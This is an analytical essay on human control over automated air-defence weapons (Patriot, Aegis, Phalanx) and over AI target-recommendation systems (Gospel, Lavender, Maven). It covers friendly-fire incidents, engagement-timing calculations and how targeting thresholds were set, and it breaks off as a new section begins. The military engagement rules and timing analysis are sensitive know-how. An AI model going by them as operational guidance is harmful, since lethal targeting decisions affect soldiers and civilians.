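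Investigators had no equivalent of the *Vincennes* tapes to resolve this, because none of the battalion's data recorders was working, according to Riggs.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was working almost alone, and better communications might have saved the aircraft. The crew that shot down White on 2 April had better communications, but these helped a false report spread, and colleagues confirmed the crew's mistake.

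### What the 18% counts

Of the 11 targets that US Patriot units engaged during the invasion, nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were friendly jets. Hawley therefore reports a friendly-fire rate of 18%, calculated as a share of all engagements.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary. Two losses in 41,000 flights is about 0.005%. This figure is useful to a pilot judging whether it is safe to fly home, and the 18% to a commander judging whether the last launch was a mistake. Both can be true because friendly flights outnumbered the missiles engaged by more than 4,000 to one, so even rare errors could make up a large share of the alarms, as the base-rate calculation shows.

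The 18% is a poor guide to future wars. With only 11 engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out near misses such as Alpha's, and a third friendly-fire incident in which a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

### Hawley's explanation

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was designed to operate at the edge of space, where almost everything on the radar would be hostile. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, and the Army at first told units not to use its automatic mode.

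In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because there was too little time to control each engagement by hand. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the war. It kept using automatic mode, assigned less experienced crews and cut their training.

Operators had once controlled each engagement themselves, but by then they mostly monitored a computer that did so and were expected to step in when it was wrong. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

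Hawley argues that Patriot's designers left operators the tasks the machine couldn't handle, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft. The Army assumed that operators would catch these errors but never tested that assumption, and it did not incorporate the test findings into their training.

Patriot crews practised set routines, which an Army board of inquiry criticised as "rote drills". Hawley describes a Patriot culture that stressed "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley doesn't put most of the blame on the soldiers, who did what the Army had taught them.

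Hawley concludes from this history that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, define "positive human control" as a firing decision that rests on conscious problem solving. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends would not meet that definition, even if every launch needed its approval.

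### Testing the claim against the technical causes

Hawley's claim is too strong if taken literally. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared on Patriot screens, yet US units fired on friendly aircraft only twice. Some of those tracks may not have met the conditions for automatic fire, but people stopped at least some mistaken firings. Before the invasion, Riggs was in a command post when a missile symbol appeared and an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting "Don't shoot!" Soldiers there said they had nearly shot down a Navy F/A-18. The episode counts only partly against Hawley because a contractor raised the alarm.

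The Tornado fits the claim better, because the crew apparently had no reason for firing beyond what the computer showed them. But equipment failures mattered at least as much. The British inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the misclassification and the launch, however badly trained the crew was. The Defense Science Board lists Mode 4's poor performance first among the shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents, and notes that training exercises had already revealed it. The second shortfall is the failure of air-defence systems to share information, and the third is Patriot's largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software.

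An expert crew in the same position would still have seen a missile symbol and received no IFF reply. Training could have taught them that a missing reply is weak evidence when IFF often fails, and that a jet descending to land can look like a missile. They might then have waited, at the risk of being killed by a real anti-radiation missile.

In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley is right about the order, Patriot was actually in automatic mode, not just de facto, and the tactical director fired it by accident. Training might have prevented this, but so might software that required confirmation before a launcher fired.

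Echo and Alpha belonged to the same battalion, so their training was probably similar. In Riggs's account, they differed mainly in that Alpha had more time. The next day Echo's screens showed 15 missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. Fifteen simultaneous missiles may have looked implausible anyway, but nobody had retrained the crew overnight, which suggests that knowing about a fault can change behaviour quickly.

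The Army already had some of that knowledge. According to an internal report quoted by Riggs, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Warning them would have been much quicker than creating a new training programme.

Hawley's claim also depends on what counts as adequate training, and Hawley admits to no longer being sure what does. Hawley thinks people are so poor at monitoring a machine for rare errors that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise one reliably. If so, training can reduce the problem but can't solve it, and commanders have to limit when they use automatic mode.

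### What the Army was advised to do, and what it did

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, made the quickest change. After White's death it barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and they did not fire again during the invasion. Hawley warns that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for such a request, but Iraq launched no more that Patriot needed to intercept, so the rule was never tested against one. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

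In October 2004, Hawley's team advised the Army to redesign the operators' role so that soldiers made the real decisions, and to develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, repairs to Mode 4, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The British Ministry of Defence reported plans to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to make the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.

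Hawley and colleagues recommended that crews first master normal operations and then practise situations in which the automation fails. They doubted that this would happen without longer training, better teaching and more motivated trainees. Army careers were another obstacle, because soldiers moved to other jobs before they became expert.

The Army tested new Patriot software in 2006. Friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were "still all-too-frequent" during the test, according to Hawley. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the existing standard provided. Those who requested its release nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

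By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added more oversight of firing decisions and begun teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications. But training was not much longer, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. Hawley was judging how well the Army had followed his own advice, so independent test results would be more convincing.

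### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, like the Army's Patriot, has automatic modes. Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy and the Army used similar technology very differently, and that the Army's choices encouraged automation bias.

| | Army Patriot | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine favoured decisions by people |
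| Staffing | Two people in a van controlled a battery's engagements | Several qualified sailors helped to identify each track |
| Training | Drills that encouraged trust in the system | A 1991 manual warned that IFF might be faulty |

Certification is harder to compare. Hawley says Army crews qualified for duty largely by completing set drills, but Kahn and colleagues don't explain how the Navy operators they call "qualified" earned that status.

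The Navy manual also states, however, that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado made much the same assumption.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the Navy's approach can also fail, citing the *Vincennes*. A closer parallel to the Tornado shootdown came a month after their paper appeared, when the *Gettysburg*'s crew, working with unreliable IFF (identification friend or foe), mistook returning friendly jets for missiles.

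Comparing only two organisations can't isolate the effect of training or doctrine. A cruiser has more sensors and a larger crew than a Patriot battery, and in 2003 Patriot's main job was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for discussion. Accident counts don't help much either, because a fair comparison would require the number of friendly aircraft each service had tracked while ready to fire, which Kahn and colleagues don't give. Their comparison does show that an organisation can choose how much to rely on the same kind of automation, but it can't show that the Navy's choices cause fewer friendly-fire deaths.

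In a 2006 test that came closer to an experiment, the Army added a Fire Coordination Center to the Patriot battalion. Hawley compares this centre to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. Friendly-fire incidents continued, but the soldiers had not reached their training goals before the test began, so the result is weak evidence about the new centre. A better experiment would train small and large teams to the same standard, then give both the same simulated raid with the same IFF faults.

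## How a recommendation becomes automatic fire in air and missile defence

An Aegis or Patriot crew can hand firing over to the computer by changing a setting. How much a person still decides depends on that setting and on how fast the threat arrives. The table places Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx on a scale from human in the loop (a person approves the system's recommendation) through human on the loop (a person can veto the system's decision to fire) to human out of the loop (the system fires when preset conditions are met).

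| Arrangement | What the person does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Decides whether to attack and carries out the attack | Aegis in "Auto SM" |
| Approval | Authorises an engagement that the computer has prepared | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Veto | Stops an engagement that will otherwise go ahead | Aegis in "Auto-Special" and Patriot in automatic mode, if there is time to react |
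| Preset conditions | Sets the conditions and switches the mode on | The same two modes if there is no time to react, and Phalanx in automatic mode |

The Aegis mode names come from the comparison by Kahn and colleagues, who note that a person can halt an engagement in Auto-Special or in Patriot's automatic mode. This is a real veto only if the supervisor has time to use it. A supervisor watching one slow track has time, but one watching eight fast missiles in the same mode probably doesn't.

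Patriot crews also choose between manual and automatic identification. If they automate identification but keep engagement semi-automatic, the computer decides what each track is and a person approves only the shot. Hawley criticises Patriot's automatic engagement mode as mostly all-or-none, because it gives operators few points at which to influence the computer's firing logic. They can, however, abort a Patriot missile in flight, so they can still veto a shot for a short time after launch.

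Aegis crews can automate identification in smaller steps. One kind of rule sends IFF queries to tracks within a given area, and another assigns identities. A third, called Drop-Track, removes tracks that look like false echoes, such as those from weather. An officer can't approve or veto an attack on an object that Drop-Track has removed from the screen.

The US Navy normally keeps a person between Aegis and its missiles. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) describes a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables the ship's missile launchers. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and found two reasons for keeping a person in control. They regarded the decision to kill as the commanding officer's, and they did not trust Aegis enough to let it fire alone.

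Phalanx, a radar-guided 20 mm gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. According to a U.S. Navy fact file, it can, without outside help, search for a target, evaluate it, fire and judge whether it has scored a kill. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, explains that such weapons are meant to respond faster than people can.

British officials have described Phalanx differently. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) quotes Lord Astor, who told Parliament in 2014 that even with weapons like Phalanx "a human is required to authorise weapons release". Both descriptions could be accurate if authorising release means switching on automatic mode, because one authorisation would then cover every shot until someone switches the mode off.

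Bode and Watts cite a 2012 Human Rights Watch description of systems like Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, in which the people supervising them have seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Accepting a plan is approval and overriding it is a veto, but these public descriptions don't settle which of the two Israeli crews use, or when. The designers of India's ballistic missile defence say more clearly that it may need a person only to abort an interception.

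### What a commander decides in advance

On Aegis, the preset conditions are "doctrine statements", if-then rules that the crew enters at a console. Montgomery explains that these rules can refer to an object's position, height, course, speed, identity and IFF reply, among other things. Before a deployment, the crew studies the weapons it is likely to face and writes rules for them. The crew should update the rules when the ship moves to another area.

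A rule against missiles that skim the sea might look like this, with invented numbers:

*If an object in the air is within 25 km, below 30 m, faster than 250 m/s, on course to pass within 2 km of the ship, and gives no valid military IFF reply, fire two missiles.*

An airliner at 9,500 metres is too high to meet these conditions, and a helicopter is too slow. A friendly fighter flying fast and low towards the ship with a broken transponder meets all of them. If the commander raised the height limit to 10,000 metres to protect against missiles that dive from above, an airliner cruising over the ship at 255 metres a second would also meet every condition, because civilian aircraft do not carry military IFF codes.

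The commander who approves such a rule therefore also relies on an estimate of who will be flying nearby. The decision specifies a sector, start and end times, a way for friendly pilots to avoid the sector, and a named person who may switch the mode off. In effect, the commander applies the earlier formula hours ahead, using a guess at the share of tracks that will be hostile.

Rules can also combine badly. Montgomery attributes much of the operators' distrust of Aegis to the fallibility of radar and to a poor understanding of how doctrine statements interact. For example, one statement might label any fast object from the north "hostile", while another tells the system to fire at any hostile object within 20 kilometres. Each could look reasonable to the person who wrote it, but together they would make the system fire at every fast aircraft that approached from the north, whatever its height.

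Sanders (2009), in *Rules of Engagement Policies Automation for Ballistic Missile Defense System*, proposed writing the rules of engagement into missile-defence software. The computer would check and enforce them, and people would keep only the power to override it. Limits on distance and speed are easy to turn into code, but "hostile intent" is much harder. The officer in the Navy training text inferred it from a radar that had stopped sweeping and fixed on one target. A programmer would have to list every signal of hostile intent in advance. This difficulty matters less for a ballistic missile already falling towards a city, the kind of threat Sanders had in mind.

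### The time budget

The need for automatic fire depends largely on how much time the crew has. Because the Earth is curved, a ship's radar can't see a low-flying missile until it comes over the horizon. Radar waves bend slightly downwards in the atmosphere, so this distance in kilometres is approximately

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea therefore first sees a missile flying at 5 metres from about 27.6 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in 92 seconds. At 850 metres a second it arrives in about 33.

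The officer can use only part of that time. Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres away, to avoid fragments and to leave its gun a last chance. An interceptor averaging 750 metres a second takes 4 seconds to cover that distance. Suppose also that the ship's equipment needs 10 seconds in total to detect the missile, build a track, identify it and launch. For the slower missile, this leaves

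(27.6 − 3) / 0.3 − 4 − 10 = 68 seconds

for a person to decide. For the faster one it leaves 15 seconds. If several missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot separately, the officer must divide that time among them.

| Missiles arriving together | Seconds for each at 300 m/s | Seconds for each at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 15 |
| 2 | 34 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

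If it takes ten seconds to check a track's speed, height and IFF reply, one officer can handle six of the slower missiles but only one of the faster ones. If the officer also makes a radio call and waits for an answer, each track might take 30 seconds in total, which leaves time for two of the slower missiles and none of the faster ones.

A captain who wants time for a second shot has to fire the first one earlier. If the crew needs five seconds to see whether the first interceptor hit, that leaves about 55 seconds to decide whether to fire at a single slower missile. Against the faster missile, the first interceptor would have to leave within six seconds of the missile crossing the horizon, but the equipment in this example needs ten, so even a fully automatic ship would get only one shot.

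The officer could instead approve fire at the whole group with one button press. That would restore the full 68 or 15 seconds, but the officer would be judging the raid as a whole and could easily miss that one of the eight tracks was a friendly jet.

Individual approval remains feasible against slower threats. A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second and a height of 100 metres comes over the horizon about 60 kilometres away. On the same assumptions, an officer has nearly 19 minutes to decide, or 28 seconds per drone in a group of 40. Earlier detection also gives the officer more time. A radar aircraft at 9,000 metres could in principle see the slower sea-skimming missile from 400 kilometres, 22 minutes before impact.

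Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, similarly divided the time that a threat allows among the steps of the kill chain. In their simulations, people decided in a low-stress scenario and had AI assistance under moderate stress, while the decision was fully automated under high stress. They left for future work how long people take to decide and what happens when several engagements overlap. Both affect the table above, so its exact limits matter less than the large gap between its two columns.

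Published reaction times can mislead readers about how long a person has to decide. Bode and Watts surveyed 28 air defence systems and report that many close-in weapons take about six seconds from detection to firing in automatic mode, and they ask how anyone could deliberate in that time. But six seconds is how quickly the weapon can fire, and the crew may be able to wait much longer. In the example with one slower missile, an officer whose approval is required has 68 seconds. In automatic mode, the ship fires as soon as its equipment is ready, so a supervisor with a veto has less than ten seconds before launch. Designers could add a delay, but that would use up some of the time automation was supposed to save.

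### The case for letting the machine fire

Automatic defence makes most sense against attacks that are hard to mistake for anything else. Hardly any friendly aircraft fly at 850 metres a second five metres above the sea. If 99 out of 100 objects that meet a narrow rule are missiles, then by the earlier formula it is better to fire unless a wrong shot is more than 99 times as bad as failing to fire at a missile. In that case, asking an officer to confirm each shot would prevent few mistakes and might get the crew killed. An article in War on the Rocks uses ship self-defence as an example of a task that can go worse with a person in the loop.

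Hawley criticises how the Army used Patriot but accepts the argument for automation against large ballistic missile attacks. He warns that operators who trust the automation too little and supervise it too closely could be overwhelmed.

Montgomery illustrates the danger of delay with a fictional American destroyer near a Chinese base in the South China Sea. Following peacetime practice, the captain has set Aegis to require an operator's permission before it fires. When supersonic missiles appear, the crew launches interceptors too late to stop them from hitting the ship.

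The captain's choice could still have been reasonable before the attack. Montgomery acknowledges that an accidental shot from an American warship there could look like an attack on China and lead to a wider conflict. Automatic mode would bring that risk on every voyage but would help only if the ship was attacked.

### Crowded airspace and modes left on

The argument for automatic fire is weaker when the targets are harder to tell apart from other aircraft. In 2003 Patriot's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a Tornado descending to land. Some attack drones fly no faster than a light aircraft or a helicopter, so a rule that covers the drones may also cover those aircraft.

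How long the mode stays on also matters. Suppose each harmless aircraft that passes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of meeting the firing conditions. If ten pass during a two-hour raid, the chance of a wrong shot is about 0.1%. If the crew forgets to switch the mode off after the raid, when there is no attack left to stop, and 200 harmless aircraft pass each day for a week, the chance of a wrong shot that week is about 13%.

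In a long war it can be hard to tell when the danger has passed. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that American forces were still guiding merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz more than nine months into the war with Iran, and that Iran had stepped up its attacks on vessels over the previous two months. A captain there may face missiles one night and mostly harmless traffic for the next week. An expiry time would make someone reconsider the rule regularly, but the rule could also expire just before an attack.

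The friendly-fire losses of 2026 are evidence about the risks of crowded airspace, but weak evidence about automatic modes. On 4 December, after a series of Iranian drone and missile threats near the strait, an American aircraft shot down a US F-16, whose pilot ejected and survived. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts four US fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the war, which matches the F-16 and the three F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March. Toropin attributes the F-15E losses to Kuwaiti air defences, while the earlier EurAsian Times report blamed a Kuwaiti fighter.

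None of these accounts records whether a person approved each shot. If pilots fired on all four jets, the losses show that keeping a person in the loop does not reliably protect friendly aircraft. In 2024 it was also a person, the captain of the *Gettysburg*, who decided to fire. A narrow automatic rule against sea-skimming missiles might have spared the two Super Hornets, since jets landing on a carrier normally fly much slower than such missiles. But a crew that feared other kinds of missile could have written a broader rule, with the same result or worse.

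Armed forces seldom publish which mode a weapon was in, so outsiders can't tell from a high interception rate in 2026 whether crews needed automatic fire to achieve it.

### Who is responsible for an automatic shot

One view is that responsibility has moved to the people who made the earlier decisions. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues for counting the control exercised by designers and by the planner who authorises a weapon to strike in a certain area. On a ship, this would include the crew members who write the doctrine statements and the captain who puts them into effect.

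Bode and Watts argue that human control has weakened as successive upgrades have turned operators from active controllers into supervisors with minimal but impossibly complex tasks. In their account, governments have come to accept this without openly deciding to. They think operators must have control at the moment of use, which means understanding how the system selects targets and what is happening around it, and being able to question its choice.

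Bode and Watts's survey is better evidence of what the weapons can do than of how crews use them. Some of it comes from manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that forces may not use every automatic capability their weapons have. Montgomery's account of the Fire Inhibit Switch gives an example of a navy limiting its use of such a capability. Bode and Watts's argument is more convincing for missile attacks that leave only seconds to respond than for air defence in general.

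Devitt (2023) asks how people can remain morally and legally responsible for systems that operate on a different time scale from human thought. One answer is to set the conditions for firing in advance, but this works only if the person who sets them knows enough. A designer may know how often the software mistakes aircraft for missiles, but not who will be flying next month. A commander may know the air traffic but not how the rules interact. The operator can see the actual track, but possibly for only a few seconds. If the weapon then shoots down a friendly jet, perhaps none of them could have foreseen it.

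Blame can still fall on the person who had the least time to act. After the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this hindsight. The crew's training, the automatic mode and the practice of keeping launchers on standby all resulted from earlier decisions by other people.

Hawley also complains that the Pentagon has never clearly defined the "positive human control" it requires of such systems. He writes that, in practice, officials have considered the requirement met with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". An operator who had no time to use the veto and had never seen the firing conditions would meet that standard.

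A written record would make it easier to hold the right person responsible. It could state who approved each rule, what area and period the rule covered, and what the approver knew about its likely errors. If a captain then kept last month's rule active in a busy strait, an inquiry could treat that as the captain's decision. That would be harder if the captain had inherited 40 rules from a previous crew and had never seen them tested together.

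## AI systems that recommend targets in Gaza and Iran

Unlike a missile flying towards a ship, most of what target-recommendation systems propose stays where it is, such as a tunnel entrance, a radar station or a family's house. A force can usually take hours to check one target, but the number of proposals uses up those hours. The working time available for each target is

(reviewers × hours each works) / number of targets

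and the attacking force largely controls all three figures.

Some targets, such as a rocket launcher or a person in a building, can move before a strike. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia of the London defence think tank RUSI, explains that strikes on these fleeting targets leave less time to estimate civilian deaths. Israel apparently relied more on such strikes as it used up the targets it had prepared before the war.

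### The Gospel and the target bank

The Israeli military had spent years building a "target bank", a list of coordinates for Hamas and Hezbollah sites and people, some precise to one floor of a building. According to a Washington Post investigation published 14 months into the Gaza war, under the older procedure analysts confirmed each entry with at least two independent sources, then a senior officer and a military lawyer approved it. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the air force bombed the targets in the bank, and the military used a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to refill it.

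The Gospel draws on hundreds of smaller prediction programs, which search a shared store of intercepted communications, satellite images and social-media data for signs of military use. One program learned to recognise a type of fabric that militants used to hide where they had dug to bury a rocket. A former officer told the Post that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. The Gospel produces coordinates, which an analyst vets before a senior officer adds them to the target bank.

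*‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, quotes former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi as saying that analysts had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, while "the machine" produced 100 a day in the 2021 war. The comparison overstates the software's effect, because Israel had also created a targeting division with hundreds of soldiers in 2019. One of those soldiers told the magazine that the division's staff were judged by how many targets they generated.

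Outsiders disagree about how much the Gospel does by itself. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI* considered it unlikely that Israel was using anything as sophisticated and autonomous as the first reports described. Sylvia had also argued that the Gospel played a limited part, but wrote in 2024 that reports on a second system, Lavender, had challenged many assumptions.

### How Lavender scored people

Lavender marks people as targets, whereas the Gospel marks buildings. +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The program then searched for the same characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and scored almost everyone from 1 to 100. Three people familiar with the system described the scoring to the Post in similar terms.

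A person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed phones or addresses. These are weak clues in a war, because people flee their homes, lose their phones or give them to relatives. A source who had worked with the developers said the training examples included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. A program trained on such people will tend to flag others who communicate as they do.

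Someone then has to choose the score at which a person becomes a target. The table shows what can happen when a force lowers that cut-off. It assumes there are 30,000 militants, roughly Israel's estimate of Hamas's membership in Gaza. At the lower cut-off, the system marks 37,000 people, as Lavender reportedly did at its peak. The other figures are invented.

| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off | Added by lowering it |
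|---|---|---|---|
| Militants marked | 18,000 | 27,000 | 9,000 |
| Other people marked | 2,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Share who are militants | 90% | 73% | 53% |

Average accuracy falls from 90% to 73%, but the machine is right about barely more than half of the 17,000 people added. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that his unit did lower the cut-off on days when it ran out of targets, because commanders kept shouting for more. He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to identify police officers and civil defence workers as targets.

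### Twenty seconds and a 10% error rate

According to +972 Magazine, staff checked several hundred randomly chosen Lavender targets by hand about two weeks into the war and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind them. One officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person to make sure the target was a man, and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

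The 10% error rate can't have held at every cut-off. If Gaza had 30,000 Hamas members, as Israel estimated, they could make up at most 81% of a list of 37,000. The share of militants could have been higher, because the list also covered Islamic Jihad and Israel's estimate may have been too low. But a sample drawn at one cut-off provides little evidence about the people added by a lower one.

Confirming that a target is male removes few mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. The check removes the 10 women and leaves 90 errors among 990 people, so the error rate drops only from 10% to 9.1%. B. said most mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check.

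The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It denies using AI to predict whether someone is a terrorist and says its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

The magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant. The claim about directives is harder to test, since officers may not have followed them.

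The Washington Post found that vetting varied more than either side describes. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. At the start of the war, the military reduced the requirement for confirming a Lavender prediction from two pieces of human intelligence to one. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

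Twenty-second approvals therefore probably happened, but they were not the only practice, and nobody outside the military can tell how many strikes followed one. Both investigations depend heavily on anonymous sources, some of whom may be the same people. +972's sources disagree about timing. Some said the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two.

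### The thresholds that commanders set

The number of civilians killed depended both on Lavender's accuracy and on how many civilian deaths Israeli commanders would accept for each target. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, told the Post that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimonies, said it was about 15 for a low-ranking militant in the Gaza war. +972's sources said it was 15 or 20, and more than 100 for some senior militant commanders. The military says it weighs each strike individually and does not apply such categories.

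If 1,000 strikes on houses each killed the marked person and ten others, 11,000 people would die. If 100 of the marked people were not militants, a version of Lavender that never made a mistake would prevent 100 of the strikes and spare 1,100 people. A limit of five civilian deaths per strike, properly applied, would prevent all 1,000 strikes.

B.'s account suggests that the limit had this kind of effect. He said that after the first week it fell from 15 to five, and attacks became "really difficult" because a whole family was often at home. Then it went up again. By his account, the change came from his superiors, not the software.

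Software also helped to produce the number that officers compared with the limit, by estimating how many civilians were in an area from drone images and phone connections to nearby masts. A count based on phones can miss young children, who rarely carry one. If the estimate is 14 and the limit is 15, an officer who knows nothing else about the house has little basis for refusing the strike.

Sylvia concludes that people's choices are solely to blame for failures of accuracy or discrimination in Israel's targeting. That seems fair for the cut-offs and civilian limits, which commanders chose, but less fair to an individual commander who couldn't tell where a recommendation came from. Former officials told the Post that reports to senior leaders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from an analyst's, even though an internal audit had found that some of the Arabic-language software misunderstood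 slang.

RUSI notes that damage assessments from earlier strikes can help correct a model, but Sylvia saw no sign that Israel was using them this way. According to +972, the army had stopped carrying them out for strikes on junior militants. If so, it had no routine way to check whether the 10% figure was still accurate.

### How Maven moves a target from image to strike

The American system covers more of the process. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven, built mainly by the data company Palantir, gathers drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents onto one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources.

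Image-recognition models search the video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. A person can accept or correct the label. When a user selects a target, Maven lists the aircraft and other weapons that could reach it and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the attack and watches the result in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

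A single system is convenient, but separate systems provided some accidental checks. A person who copied coordinates from one terminal to another had a chance to notice that they were for a hospital. In a single system, a wrong label can pass from the first detection to the strike order without anyone retyping it. But retyping also causes errors, and a shared map can show a list of protected buildings beside the target.

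Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the planning process that Maven fits into. Intelligence staff compile a database of thousands of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools. Specialists match the targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Other staff turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for aircrews. Pentagon policy still requires a person to select every target.

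Accuracy figures for Maven are scarce. In a widely repeated comparison, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for analysts of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Those tests took place well before the Iran war, and CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since its early exercises, so the figures are not a sound basis for judging the current system. The tests also measured only object recognition, and a model can correctly identify a truck without determining whose it is or who is standing next to it.

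### What the language models do

Until 2026 the large language model in Maven was Anthropic's Claude. Accounts of its role differ. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes a combined system that could list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance and produce new lists after processing damage reports. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on, similar to a sophisticated interface, that helped other modules work together and did not itself recommend targets.

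The two descriptions may differ little in practice. A former Maven technology chief said language models could take in thousands of detections from the image models and find patterns over time. If an officer asks for the ten most important radar stations and the language model retrieves and sorts them, it affects which targets the officer sees first, even if other software found all of them.

Language models also add a new kind of error, the invented summary. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, told Harding in *AI at war in Iran* that nobody can tell an accurate summary from an invented one. That is true of someone who reads only the summary. A reviewer who checks the source documents can often tell, but checking uses up some of the time the summary saved.

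The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026 after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have agreed to supply models for classified networks, so the division of work inside Maven may already have changed.

### Staff, users and targets struck

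The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency, 20 people doing the work of 2,000, comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date it to 2022, while the assessment that CSIS quotes refers to exercises in 2023 and 2024. The figure compares the output of a team in an exercise with that of a wartime staff in 2003. It does not show how many wrong targets the smaller team would catch when an enemy was trying to deceive it.

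According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, an earlier report from the same research centre as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco gave the ultimate aim as helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally and did nothing else, they would have 72 seconds for each decision, though not all of these decisions would be strikes.

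The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the first large test. American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Harding reports 5,500 strikes in 11 days, and Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. If these counts measure the same thing, the pace fell from 1,000 on the first day to about 450 a day for the next ten days and about 280 a day after that.

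Israel attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of its campaign in Gaza, or nearly 430 a day. The United States averaged about 340 a day in Iran, and Israel had averaged between 100 and 125 a day in the 2014 Gaza war.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's conference remarks reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Most of these users probably never review a strike, since the Pentagon is distributing Maven to every command and to the National Guard Bureau.

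### What a reviewer can do in the time

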